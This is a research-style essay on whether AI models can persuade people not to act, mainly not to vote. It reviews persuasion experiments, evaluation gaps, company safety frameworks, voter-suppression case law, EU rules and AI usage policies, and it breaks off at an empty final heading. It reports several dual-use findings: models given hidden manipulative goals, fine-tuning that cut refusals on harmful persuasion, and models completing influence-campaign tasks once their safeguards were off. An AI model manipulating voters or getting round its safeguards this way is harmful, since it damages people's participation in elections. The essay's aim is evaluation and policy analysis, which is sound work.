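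That decline is less reassuring when a message is meant to discourage action than when it is meant to change opinions. Someone who wants to change public opinion on immigration needs the change to last, but a message that keeps people from voting only has to work until the polls close.

### Tests that measure action

In the fourth experiment, participants talked with an AI model or a canvasser about Save the Children and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. Donating is a real action, but the AI only encouraged it, so the experiment can't show whether the same model could talk people out of donating.

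Reversing the instruction would not be enough if few people give or sign in the first place. Suppose 5% of a group would sign a petition without persuasion. In the threshold model of turnout, a weak discouraging push of 0.05 standard deviations lowers signing by only half a percentage point, and researchers would need about 29,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If half the group would sign, they would need about 9,900 per group. Rare actions are much better suited to testing encouragement than discouragement.

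The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues include one case in which AI persuasion made people less likely to act. Participants in the first experiment raised money for the organisation behind a petition and could then switch it to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. Those who had talked with the persuasive AI were 11.3 percentage points less likely to switch it. The AI had promoted the organisation's cause, so this probably reflects loyalty to the organisation rather than discouragement. Still, it shows that an experiment can detect a fall in an action when enough people would otherwise take it.

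Google DeepMind has run the most elaborate company test. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind the manipulation results in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, the document that reports a model's abilities and risks at release. The nine studies included 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, investment and health. One group talked with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. A second group talked with a model that had the hidden goal but no such instructions, and a third read cards with one-sided arguments.

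After the policy conversations, participants could say whether they would sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a non-profit the researchers had invented. People who had talked with either version of the model were more willing to sign than people who had read the cards. Telling the model to manipulate made no detectable difference to willingness to sign.

The petition always matched the opinion the participant had just given. This is a sensible way to test whether people will act on a new belief, and a participant who kept their opinion but lost the will to act on it would mean one fewer signature. But the study never used the model to try to produce that result. The comparison group had also read one-sided arguments, so if the cards and the conversations both made people less willing to act, the study would have found no difference.

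Akbulut and colleagues also counted how often the model used any of eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, pressure to conform and attempts to make people doubt their surroundings. At least one appeared in 30.3% of responses when the model was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. This count would probably include a claim that every election is rigged, but it would miss a calm, accurate explanation that one vote almost never decides anything, because that uses none of the eight tactics. Using more tactics also did not reliably persuade more people, since appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief. A low count is therefore poor evidence that a model can't discourage people from acting.

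Lin and colleagues looked for inaction, but many of their participants started at the top of the scale and none had a neutral conversation. The petition experiments included no instruction to discourage action. No experiment described here combined such an instruction with a neutral conversation, a real action, and participants who might or might not act.

### Tests in which the audience is a model

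Human experiments are slow and expensive, so developers also use automated tests in which one model tries to persuade another. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which measures whether a model will try to persuade, not whether it succeeds. The tested model talks for three rounds with a simulated person who doubts a statement, and a third model judges whether each of the tested model's messages attempts to persuade that person. The 600 statements range from harmless facts to incitement to murder.

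In the reported results, the model always argues for adopting a belief. Tests of this kind could still cover inaction, because "you should stay at home on election day" is a belief. The obstacle is the choice of topics, since none of the six categories is about political participation, although some of the controversial topics might touch on it.

Kowal and colleagues also describe two older tests that OpenAI reported in its system cards from early 2025. In MakeMePay, a model tries to get another model to donate money, and in MakeMeSay, it tries to get the other model to say a particular word. Both test whether a model can bring about an act, rather than change an opinion, but neither tests whether it can prevent one.

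*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) bases its test on Bayesian persuasion, a theory that could easily handle inaction. In this theory, a sender decides in advance what information to reveal in each situation, and a receiver who knows this rule updates her beliefs correctly and then chooses an action. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 60% chance that a race is close, and votes only if the chance is above 50%. A sender who wants her to stay at home always publishes a lopsided poll when the race is settled, and publishes one two-thirds of the time when it is close. She then sees a lopsided poll 80% of the time (40% from settled races and two-thirds of 60% from close ones). Half of those polls come from close races, so seeing one lowers her estimate to 50% and she stays at home. She would always have voted if she had no information, and would have stayed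 at home only 40% of the time if she had full information.

In Cheng and You's test, a language model acts as the receiver and chooses how strongly to agree with a claim. Researchers could have it choose between voting and abstaining instead. But the simulated voter would respond to the odds of affecting the result, whereas people who vote from duty mostly don't. Cheng and You also used their test to train models and made even a small one considerably more persuasive, so a version that rewarded abstention could train a model to discourage people from voting.

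The table shows what each test could reveal in the form in which the researchers ran it.

| Test | What the model tries to do | Direction | Outcome | Would more inaction show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Change an opinion on a policy | For and against | Agreement | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, expert persuaders, experiments 1–3 | Win support for a policy | For | Agreement | No |
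| The same, experiment 4 | Get people to donate | Encouraging | Money given | No, the model only encourages |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | Get people to sign | Encouraging | Signatures, donations, clicks | No, the model only encourages |
| Akbulut and colleagues, policy studies | Change an opinion on a policy | For and against | Belief, willingness to sign, donations | Only as a side effect |
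| Lin and colleagues, US experiment | Promote a candidate and discourage the rival's supporters from voting | Encouraging and discouraging | Voting likelihood | Partly, as many people started at 100 |
| Kowal and colleagues | Get a simulated person to adopt a belief | For | Whether the model tries | No |
| MakeMePay and MakeMeSay | Get another model to pay or say a word | Encouraging | Whether it does | No |
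| Cheng and You | Get a simulated person to endorse a claim | For | Stance | No |

### What companies and the EU count as a risk

A company is more likely to test for discouragement if its safety policy treats manipulation as a serious risk. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangers the company checks for before releasing a model, listed persuasion as one of four tracked categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk of GPT-4o, released in 2024, as "medium".

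In April 2025 OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its Preparedness Framework. The company said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. These steps may prevent some discouraging content, but they don't test how well a new model could discourage people from acting. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a wider matter for society and regulators.

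Under the criteria in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. Discouraging voters fits some of these well, since researchers can measure turnout and nobody can restore a vote after the polls close. It could also count as new, even though campaigns did it long before AI, because the framework includes harms that AI makes possible at a cost that wasn't achievable before. Severity is harder to establish because OpenAI reserves the term "severe harm" for disasters that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A stolen election would qualify only if the winner went on to cause harm on that scale. Leaving persuasion out is therefore consistent with OpenAI's definition, and people who object to the omission are disputing that definition.

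Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model that reached the threshold would need extra safeguards. The company told Axios that it had developed new tests, including some with human participants. The current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies the threshold to models able to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The company calls this threshold "exploratory" and says it may change substantially.

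Because the threshold mentions behaviour, it could cover persuading people not to vote. But it also requires a change in beliefs, so a strict reader might exclude a model that only distracted people until the deadline had passed. The threshold applies only to what happens during conversations with the model, which excludes discouraging posts that a model writes for someone else to publish. Akbulut and colleagues also exclude such posts from their tests.

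The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. The tier applies to weapons and to risks from AI research and misaligned models, but not yet to manipulation. A model that could lower turnout by two points in local elections would therefore probably fall below all of the framework's thresholds. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new tier but criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

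According to Akbulut and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act and voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models both define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. This makes tests difficult to design, because researchers can't ethically inflict significant harm on participants to measure it and have to use something milder. Another problem is that a person who doesn't vote loses very little individually, even if many people not voting changes who governs them. Akbulut and colleagues argue that small harms to individuals can add up to a large one for society, and they designed their studies partly to look for signs of this.

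### A test that could detect it

A better test would randomly assign people to conversations in which the same model encourages them to act, discourages them from acting, or discusses a neutral topic. The model should not also promote a candidate, as it did in the American experiment, because that makes the results harder to interpret. The encouraging conversation would help check whether the test can detect a change in participation. If encouragement raises participation and discouragement doesn't lower it, the difference between their effects is probably real. If neither has any effect, the test may not be sensitive enough to show one.

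A fourth group could talk with the released model, given no instructions to persuade, and ask it whether taking part is worthwhile. This would be the closest to how people ordinarily ask an assistant for advice.

The participants should be people who sometimes take part, chosen from past records where possible. Before and after the conversation, they would say how useful, demanding and important they think the action is, how likely they are to take it, and which side they support. The researchers would then record whether they take it. If participation fell while support for each side stayed the same, that would be the clearest case of persuasion towards inaction.

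The main cost is the number of people. Take a fall in turnout from 65%, the share of American voting-age citizens who voted in 2024, to 63%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.65 × 0.35 + 0.63 × 0.37] ÷ (0.65 − 0.63)²

The figure 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. The term in brackets measures how much individual outcomes vary and comes to 0.4606. The denominator is 0.0004, so n is about 9,000 per group, or 27,000 people for three groups. Paying them £1.40 each for a seven-minute conversation, the rate in the petition experiments, would cost about £38,000.

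Halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. Detecting a fall from 65% to 64% takes about 36,000 people per group, while detecting a fall from 65% to 60% takes about 1,500. With 1,000 people per group, the smallest fall that a study could reliably detect is about six points. If a company ran a study of that size and found no effect, it would have evidence that its model does not discourage people on a large scale, but it could not conclude that the model is safe, because the study could have missed a smaller effect.

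Good records can reduce the number of participants a study needs. If past voting and other known facts explain 30% of the variation in who votes, about 6,300 people per group would be enough. Participants who drop out or ignore the chatbot increase the number needed. If half of each group never engages, the average effect halves and the study needs four times as many people.

### Substitutes for a real election

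Running this test on verified turnout would mean leaving people discouraged until the polls closed, which raises the same objections that stop researchers from trying to lower turnout. Researchers need an action that matters to participants but that participants can still take later if a chatbot talks them out of it.

Researchers could use laboratory votes to test whether a chatbot discourages people from acting. *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (2026) reports an experiment in which people could vote at a cost or abstain over several rounds. They voted less as the cost rose, and those who abstained in one round tended to abstain in the next, especially if abstaining had just brought them an above-average return. Researchers could have a chatbot try to discourage players before one round, then see whether the effect carried over into later ones. Because it might, they should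 not use a player's later rounds as the neutral comparison. Players risk only a little money and see the result at once, but such games may exaggerate how easily people are discouraged, as the game about election forecasts probably did.

Petitions are closer to politics. Researchers could choose petitions that most participants say they intend to sign, then assign each person to a discouraging or a neutral conversation. If 60% would sign after the neutral conversation, detecting a fall to 55% after the discouraging one would take about 1,500 people per group.

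Offering the petition again after the debriefing would also show whether the debriefing had worked. Akbulut and colleagues end their studies with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. The quiz tests whether people understood what happened, but not whether the persuasion has worn off. If the discouraged group still signed less often than the neutral group, the debriefing would have failed for some people, and researchers shouldn't rely on it in a study of voting.

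Researchers could study how a chatbot discourages complaints by testing whether it can discourage people from claiming money they are owed. Every participant would be owed a small extra payment that they had to claim with a short form, and a chatbot would tell some of them that claiming was slow and hardly worth the trouble. Nearly everyone has a reason to claim, so enough people should do so without this discouragement for a drop to be detectable. At the end, the researchers would pay everyone, including those who hadn't claimed.

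Using simulated voters avoids the ethical problem. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) describes a simulated social network in which language models play voters, rate their likelihood of voting from 0 to 4, and finally vote or abstain. The researchers used it to study messages that encourage voting, but it could test discouraging ones just as easily. The results would come from models imitating people, so they would need checking against data on real voters. They could be compared with the results of the Michigan letters and the Colorado postcards, but the models' training data may include accounts of both, so unpublished experiments would be a fairer check.

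### Whether a model agrees to write it

It is easier to test whether a model will produce discouraging content on request. The models in the experiments were seldom reluctant to persuade. Chen and colleagues found only one conversation, in their second experiment, in which a chatbot declined to argue for its assigned side and discussed both sides instead. But arguing about the minimum wage is a normal part of politics, so this is weak evidence of how the same models would respond to a request to keep a particular group from voting.

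A test's result may depend heavily on how the requests are worded. Kowal and colleagues found that GPT-4o tried to persuade a simulated person to commit seriously harmful acts in 59 of 100 cases, but refused all 100 requests for direct help with the same acts. A test of discouraging content should therefore include several kinds of request, such as having the model talk to a voter directly, write a post for someone else, or advise a campaign. It should also include legitimate requests, such as an honest question about voting in a safe seat, because a model that refused everything would pass a test made up only of harmful ones.

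Scoring the answers would be harder than it was for most of the topics Kowal and colleagues used. Their judging model agreed with human raters 84% of the time on whether a message was trying to persuade, and they warn that raters may be inconsistent about indirect attempts. Discouragement is often indirect. Advice to wait until next week and think it over can look neutral, but it can keep someone from voting if the election comes first, so the judge would need to know the election date.

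Refusal rates also apply only to the version of the model tested. Kowal and colleagues retrained GPT-4o through OpenAI's customisation service and cut its refusals on the harmful topics from between 9% and 39%, depending on the kind of harm, to 2% or less. After the researchers told the companies about their results, a newer version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade people on these topics far less often. A developer could run the refusal test on every release and keep the large human experiment for models whose abilities have clearly grown. That experiment should use a version that follows the discouraging instructions, because refusals would prevent it from measuring how persuasive the model could be without its safeguards.

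## What the law forbids and what it leaves alone

Anyone testing whether a model will write discouraging messages has to decide which ones it should refuse, and the law is an obvious place to look. US law distinguishes threats, false statements about how, when or whether a person may vote, and honest or arguable claims that voting isn't worth it. Governments may punish the threats and the lies, though the statutes that do so have large gaps. The First Amendment protects almost all claims that voting is pointless.

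The gaps in the law are widest for lies about voting. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. But no federal statute explicitly prohibits such messages. Senator Barack Obama introduced a bill to prohibit them in 2007, but it did not pass. Prosecutors and voters have therefore had to rely on laws about conspiracy, intimidation and telephone calls.

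### The cloned Biden voice

Two days before New Hampshire's January 2024 primary, the political consultant Steve Kramer had nearly 10,000 automated calls sent to voters in the state. The calls played an imitation of Joe Biden's voice asking Democrats to "save your vote for the November election" and saying that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump. According to the League of Women Voters, which sued Kramer, the calls also displayed a prominent local Democrat's phone number.

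The recording falsely implied that voting in the primary would prevent people from voting in November. But its claim that a vote in the primary made no difference was arguable. The table shows how each law applied to the call.

| Proceeding | What the law forbids | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Communications Commission | False caller identification meant to defraud or harm | $6 million fine |
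| State criminal trial | Voter suppression and impersonating a candidate | Acquittal, June 2025 |
| Civil suit, Voting Rights Act | Intimidating, threatening or coercing voters | Liable, no damages |
| Civil suit, Telephone Consumer Protection Act | Artificial or recorded voices in calls to homes without consent | $1,500 per plaintiff |
| Civil suit, New Hampshire election law | Hiding a recorded message's sponsor or misrepresenting a call's origin | $6,000 per plaintiff |

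The damages come from *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Steve Kramer* (2025), in which a federal magistrate judge in New Hampshire recommended tripling the basic awards because Kramer had acted knowingly. The Center Square reported that the district judge accepted the recommendations. Kramer owes three voters a total of $22,500, but he told Insurance Journal (2025) that he would not pay because a jury had already acquitted him on 22 counts. He also refuses to pay the federal fine. The acquittal does not cancel the civil judgment, which rests on different statutes and a lower standard of proof.

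Kramer owes money only for how he made the call. If he had published the same words on a website under his own name, the telephone and caller-identification laws would not have applied. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial, so using one to phone people at home generally requires their consent. That requirement does not cover a chatbot that people talk to in a browser.

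The finding under the Voting Rights Act is potentially much broader, because section 11(b) of the act applies to any medium. The ruling is a fairly weak precedent, though Free Speech For People, which represented the plaintiffs, calls it "important". Kramer never answered the lawsuit, so the court treated the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, and nobody argued his side. The magistrate judge also assumed, without deciding, that private citizens can sue under section 11(b), a question on which courts disagree. All three plaintiffs had recognised the call as a fake and voted anyway, but the section also forbids failed attempts.

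The plaintiffs wanted an order telling Kramer to obey the relevant laws in general. The magistrate judge thought this too vague and listed specific acts to forbid instead, such as running deceptive and coercive robocall campaigns, faking a person's speech in election calls without their consent, and hiding who paid for a recorded message. Kramer can still tell people openly that a primary is a waste of their time.

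### Voting by text message

In the week before the 2016 election, Douglass Mackey, who had 51,000 Twitter followers under the name Ricky Vaughn, posted two images and reposted a third. The images told Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by texting "Hillary" to a five-digit number. Similar images were already circulating. About 5,000 people texted the number, and about 98% of them received an automatic reply saying that the ad had nothing to do with the Clinton campaign. Prosecutors presented no evidence that Mackey's posts had kept anyone from voting.

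Prosecutors charged him under a law from the years after the Civil War that makes it a crime for two or more people to conspire to "injure, oppress, threaten, or intimidate" anyone exercising a constitutional right. The jury told the judge that it could not agree, but later convicted him in March 2023, and the judge sentenced him to seven months in prison.

In *United States v. Mackey* (2025), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed the conviction and ordered an acquittal. Mackey belonged to a private Twitter group whose members had discussed how to make such images convincing. But the group received more than 600 messages a day, only 12 of the messages in evidence concerned the scheme, and prosecutors could not show that he had seen any of those 12. He had downloaded his two images from a public message board. Without proof of an agreement, there was no conspiracy, and the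 law doesn't cover someone who posts such a lie alone, even if he means to cheat people of their votes. Six months after the reversal, Kim and colleagues still mentioned the conviction as if it stood.

The appeals court assumed, without deciding, that tricking someone out of a vote counts as injuring them under this law. Prosecutors can therefore try again with better evidence of a conspiracy, though such evidence may become harder to get. In 2016, people who wanted to spread a lie widely had good reason to plan it together, and their messages could prove an agreement. Someone with a swarm of AI-controlled accounts needs no human partners, and a program is presumably not a second "person" who can conspire.

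### A warning that a court treated as a threat

In August 2020 the political operatives Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman sent a recorded call to 85,307 phone numbers, choosing cities for their Black neighbourhoods. They paid the calling company $1,000 and an actress $250. The actress posed as a member of a civil rights organisation and said that police would use the personal details of people who voted by mail to track down old warrants, and that credit card companies would use them to collect debts. She also said that the government's disease-control agency wanted the records to track people for mandatory vaccination.

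In March 2023, a federal judge in New York ruled in *National Coalition on Black Civic Participation v. Jacob Wohl* (published by FindLaw) that both men had violated section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act and several other laws. The judge held that a message is intimidation if a reasonable person who knew the context would take it as a threat of injury meant to deter voting. The injury can be an arrest or a debt collector's visit, and the message does not have to stop anyone from voting. One recipient with an old criminal conviction gave up his plan to vote by mail, voted in person during the pandemic, and later had his name taken off the electoral roll.

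Wohl and Burkman did not control the police or the credit card companies, so their false warning was about what others would do. The judge nevertheless called the warning a "true threat", a kind of speech that the First Amendment does not protect. That part of the reasoning looks vulnerable because three months later, in *Counterman v. Colorado*, the Supreme Court described true threats as statements that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence.

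The judge's alternative reasoning is more convincing. Even if the call was not a threat, its claims were false, easy to check and about voting procedure rather than anything on the ballot. The government may restrict such statements more easily than political opinions, and it has a strong interest in protecting elections. On this reasoning, the call was a lie about voting, like Mackey's posts. The Michigan Supreme Court took a similar approach in 2024 when it considered criminal charges over the same call. It held that the state's law covers otherwise protected speech only if the speech is an intentional falsehood about voting requirements or procedures, meant to deter or influence voters.

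Wohl and Burkman settled the New York case in April 2024. According to CJME, they agreed to pay $1 million, which would fall to about $400,000 if they met a series of deadlines or rise to $1.25 million if they missed an early one. AM 590 The Answer's *2 conservative operatives get probation for robocalls to discourage Black Detroit voters* reports that an Ohio judge had ordered 500 hours of community service related to voter registration. In Michigan they pleaded no contest and received a year's probation in December 2025, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Burkman and Wohl Sentenced for Intimidating Voters in Robocall Case* (2025).

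In an earlier proposal, written in 2019, Wohl planned to build left-wing pages with a large following and then use them to tell followers not to vote, much as the Russian agency had done in 2016. The judge cited the proposal as evidence of Wohl's intent. But section 11(b) would probably not have applied if he had carried out the plan using only opinions, without threats or lies about voting procedure.

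### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act restricts techniques, whatever the subject. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, bans selling or using an AI system when all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
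- People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

The act does not specify whether staying at home counts as taking a decision. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices (2025) compare the act's test with a similar one in the EU's consumer directive, which explicitly counts a choice not to act. By that analogy, a voter whom a chatbot deceived into abstaining has taken a decision under the ban. Distraction fits the test less well, since someone who misses a deadline because a chatbot kept changing the subject may never have decided anything.

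Significant harm is the harder condition to meet. The guidelines concentrate on physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and losing one vote is none of these. A regulator could argue that the act also covers harm to groups, and that the guidelines treat harm as more serious when it is widespread or hard to reverse. That argument might succeed against a system that kept thousands of people from voting in a close election, but it would be much weaker if the system discouraged a few hundred and the result stayed the same.

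The guidelines also permit persuasion that is open about its aims and respects people's ability to choose. An assistant that accurately tells someone their seat is safe therefore does not break the ban. A campaign that copied the American chatbot experiment, introducing its chatbot as neutral while it argued for abstaining, would come much closer to breaking it. The act also classes systems intended to influence voting behaviour as high-risk, which does not ban them but requires measures such as risk management and human oversight.

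### The case for leaving honest discouragement legal

The government that enforces a ban on discouraging voters usually has an interest in the result. Such a ban can also outlaw honest advice, since the most honest political advice is sometimes to boycott the election. In 2021 Hong Kong made it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to publicly urge people during an election period to spoil their ballots or not vote. The authorities had just restricted who could stand for election, so the new offence also took away one of the few remaining ways to object.

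A broad ban on discouragement would also cover true and useful statements, such as a reporter's account of long queues or a statistician's estimate of the chance that one vote decides an election. US labour law handles a similar problem without such a ban. Employers may argue against joining a union if they do not threaten reprisals or promise benefits. Under *NLRB v. Gissel Packing* (1969), they may also predict bad consequences, but only about things beyond their control and based on objective facts.

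The main objection is that a true statement can still be part of a scheme to keep a chosen group from voting. It can reach them on the last evening of the campaign, when nobody has time to reply. The objection is serious, but it concerns who is speaking, to whom and when. Governments can regulate these things without banning the opinion itself.

Laws against deceptive AI content face a similar difficulty if they cover more than voting procedure. California's AB 2839 restricted a wide range of deceptively altered election material, including material about candidates. The maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris challenged the law, and a federal judge struck it down on free-speech grounds in August 2025. A law confined to false voting instructions would be more likely to survive a court challenge.

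### Regulating sponsors and targeting

Kim and colleagues attribute the spread of suppression advertisements from undisclosed sponsors to weak online disclosure rules and to the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which let outside groups spend without limit. But the decision also upheld disclosure requirements, so Congress could strengthen them. Federal rules on naming sponsors mostly cover political committees, requests for donations, and advertisements for or against a particular candidate. An advertisement from anyone else that tells people not to vote, without naming a candidate, can fall outside these rules.

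The judgment against Kramer shows that a court can enforce a disclosure rule without deciding whether voting in the primary was worthwhile. To find him liable under New Hampshire's election laws, the court needed to establish only that the recording did not name its sponsor and that its apparent origin was false.

The European Union's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, goes further. It covers paid messages designed to influence voting behaviour, so a paid call to abstain should count. Advertisements must name their sponsor and disclose any targeting. Online targeting requires the person's explicit consent, and advertisers may not profile people using data about their ethnicity or political opinions. Under such rules, the Russian agency's targeting of Black readers with boycott advertisements would probably have been illegal, regardless of the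 advertisements' content.

These rules have drawbacks. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court protected a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax, because people with unpopular views may have good reason to hide their names. A rule limited to large-scale paid advertising is easier to defend than one that covers every leaflet. Google and Meta also responded to the European regulation by ending political advertising in the EU, so groups that encourage voting lost a useful way to reach people.

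Disclosure rules help even though hostile senders will lie on the forms, because proving that a sponsor hid its name is usually easier than proving that a message was intimidating. But these rules do little about unpaid posts from fake accounts, and nothing about private conversations with a chatbot, where nobody has bought an advertisement. When someone asks a chatbot whether to bother voting, the answer depends mainly on the rules the company has set for its model.

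## How assistants should handle requests for discouraging content

AI companies' published rules differ most on honest attempts to discourage people from acting. Most prohibit using a chatbot to spread a false polling date, but far fewer cover a true or arguable claim that voting is pointless.

### What the companies forbid

OpenAI's election policy of January 2024 banned using its tools to discourage people from voting. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, now ban "demobilization activities", a broader term that isn't limited to elections or deception. OpenAI does not define the term. The ban appears under a general rule against manipulating people, exploiting them or interfering with their rights, so a lenient reader could conclude that it covers only manipulative demobilization.

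OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, includes a commitment not to let anyone use them for "eroding participation in civic processes". That could cover public consultations and petitions as well as elections. The commitment appears in an overview written mainly for human readers, before the direct instructions to the model. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

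OpenAI is much clearer about scale. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allow a candidate to get help with a speech, but prohibit anyone from producing campaign messages for separate groups of voters, working out which voter should get which message, or running a public campaign chatbot. These limits cover messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, so a call to boycott an election may fall outside them.

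According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), requests for images that may discourage voting now produce cartoon-like illustrations, which leaves room for social commentary without creating fake evidence. The ban on demobilization still applies to these cartoons. OpenAI evidently accepts that some discouraging images are legitimate, but users have to guess which ones it allows.

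Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has narrowed its rules on political content. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) banned all political campaigning and listed "discouraging participation in an election" among the forbidden uses. The *Usage policy update* of August 2025 explains that the blanket ban had hindered policy research, civic education and political writing, but it kept a ban on targeting voters. The current *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to the tracking site ConductAtlas, does not contain that ban. It prohibits efforts to "suppress voter turnout or discourage legitimate political participation through deception or intimidation". This prohibition also covers protests and petitions, but not honest discouragement. Separate clauses forbid fake personas and hidden sponsorship.

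Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, a document describing the character and values it wants the model to have. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), one of the constitution's principles is to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour. Taken literally, this principle covers the view that people shouldn't vote.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes made "in order to deceive", and allows exceptions for educational and artistic work. The policy of SpaceXSI (2026), formerly xAI, does not mention elections or participation, but it bans forged documents, fake accounts and deceptive impersonation.

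Meta has the most explicit rule against using true statements to discourage people, but it covers advertisements and not what its AI assistant writes. Under Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*, advertisements in six countries "must not discourage people from voting", whether or not they are truthful. Meta (2026) also blocks new political advertisements in the last week of a US campaign, because opponents may not have time to answer new claims.

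| Company | What the rules apply to | Honest discouragement | Beyond elections? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Use of its services | Apparently banned, but undefined | Yes |
| Anthropic | Use of its services | Allowed | Yes, political participation generally |
| Google | Use of its generative AI | Allowed | Yes, governmental processes |
| Meta | Advertisements in six countries | Banned | No |
| SpaceXSI | Use of its services | Allowed | Only general rules on deception |

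None of these rules mentions union votes or consumer complaints. OpenAI's rules come closest because they forbid interfering with people's human rights or their access to critical services.

### How models behave when tested

Anthropic published the most detailed compliance figures in April 2026. Its main test used 300 harmful prompts, such as requests for election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign content, so a model that refused everything would have scored 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to all but one (99.8%).

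Even if a model makes no mistakes on 300 harmful prompts, its true failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 1%. More importantly, the test measures whether Claude follows Anthropic's policy, which permits honest discouragement. A model could score 100% and still write truthful messages telling a rival's supporters that their efforts are futile. Anthropic gives no separate result for discouraging content. Its post *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) says that testers included requests for voter suppression tactics that year, but it gives no scores.

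A second test simulated longer conversations in which someone tries, step by step, to run an influence operation with fake personas or fabricated content. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time. Even these low failure rates matter because an operator can try again. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 46%. With a 10% chance per attempt, it would be 65%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may fail repeatedly on one tactic and never on another. Anthropic also adds monitoring after release, which could catch someone who keeps trying.

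Anthropic also tested whether models could run a whole influence campaign without human prompting. The latest models refused nearly every task when their safeguards were on. Without the safeguards, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic judged that the models would still need substantial human direction.

Outside researchers also tested chatbots before the 2026 midterms. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes the journalist Toluse Olorunnipa, who reports that several chatbots produced realistic pictures of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox and of FBI agents investigating a voter-registration group, as well as fake government documents and deepfake videos of officials. The quoted passage gives no success rate, so these results can't be compared with Anthropic's. The researchers were testing for misinformation,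 but such pictures could also discourage people, for example by making them afraid to register.

Companies may also fail to enforce their rules. OpenAI already banned political campaigning when the Mozilla Foundation used an ordinary ChatGPT subscription to produce personalised US campaign advertisements in about five minutes. Little can be inferred about current models from this early test, but it is a reason to check whether models follow each rule instead of assuming they do.

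### Lies and threats

Checking the polling dates in a request is more useful than refusing every request that mentions one. If a user asks for a text message that gives a rival's supporters the wrong date, the assistant should refuse and give the correct date, with a link to the election office. If the user seems to have made an honest mistake, such as putting last year's date on a leaflet, the assistant should correct the date and finish the leaflet.

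An assistant should also refuse to write a threat, even a truthful one, such as a message from a landlord who really will evict tenants for voting. It should help with an accurate warning, such as a notice that flooding has closed the road to a polling station, and explain in it how people can still vote. If the user has received a threat, the assistant should help them keep a record of it and report it.

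### True messages for the other side's voters

An assistant should refuse when a campaign worker asks for 200 short messages telling a rival's supporters that their votes won't matter, with a different version for each age group and neighbourhood. It should refuse even though every sentence might be defensible, given how small the chance of casting the deciding vote is in most elections. It can offer to help the campaign win these voters over or turn out its own supporters.

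The best reason to refuse to write messages that discourage an opponent's supporters from voting is that they depend on hiding the campaign's motive. A voter who learned that a rival campaign was paying to keep people like them at home would probably conclude that their votes mattered after all. Hiding the motive could count as deception, which would bring the messages under Anthropic's ban. But if the campaign signed them and included no false statements, the ban's wording would not clearly apply. A rule against messages designed to lower turnout in a group chosen for its politics would cover these messages too.

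### A boycott essay and an honest question

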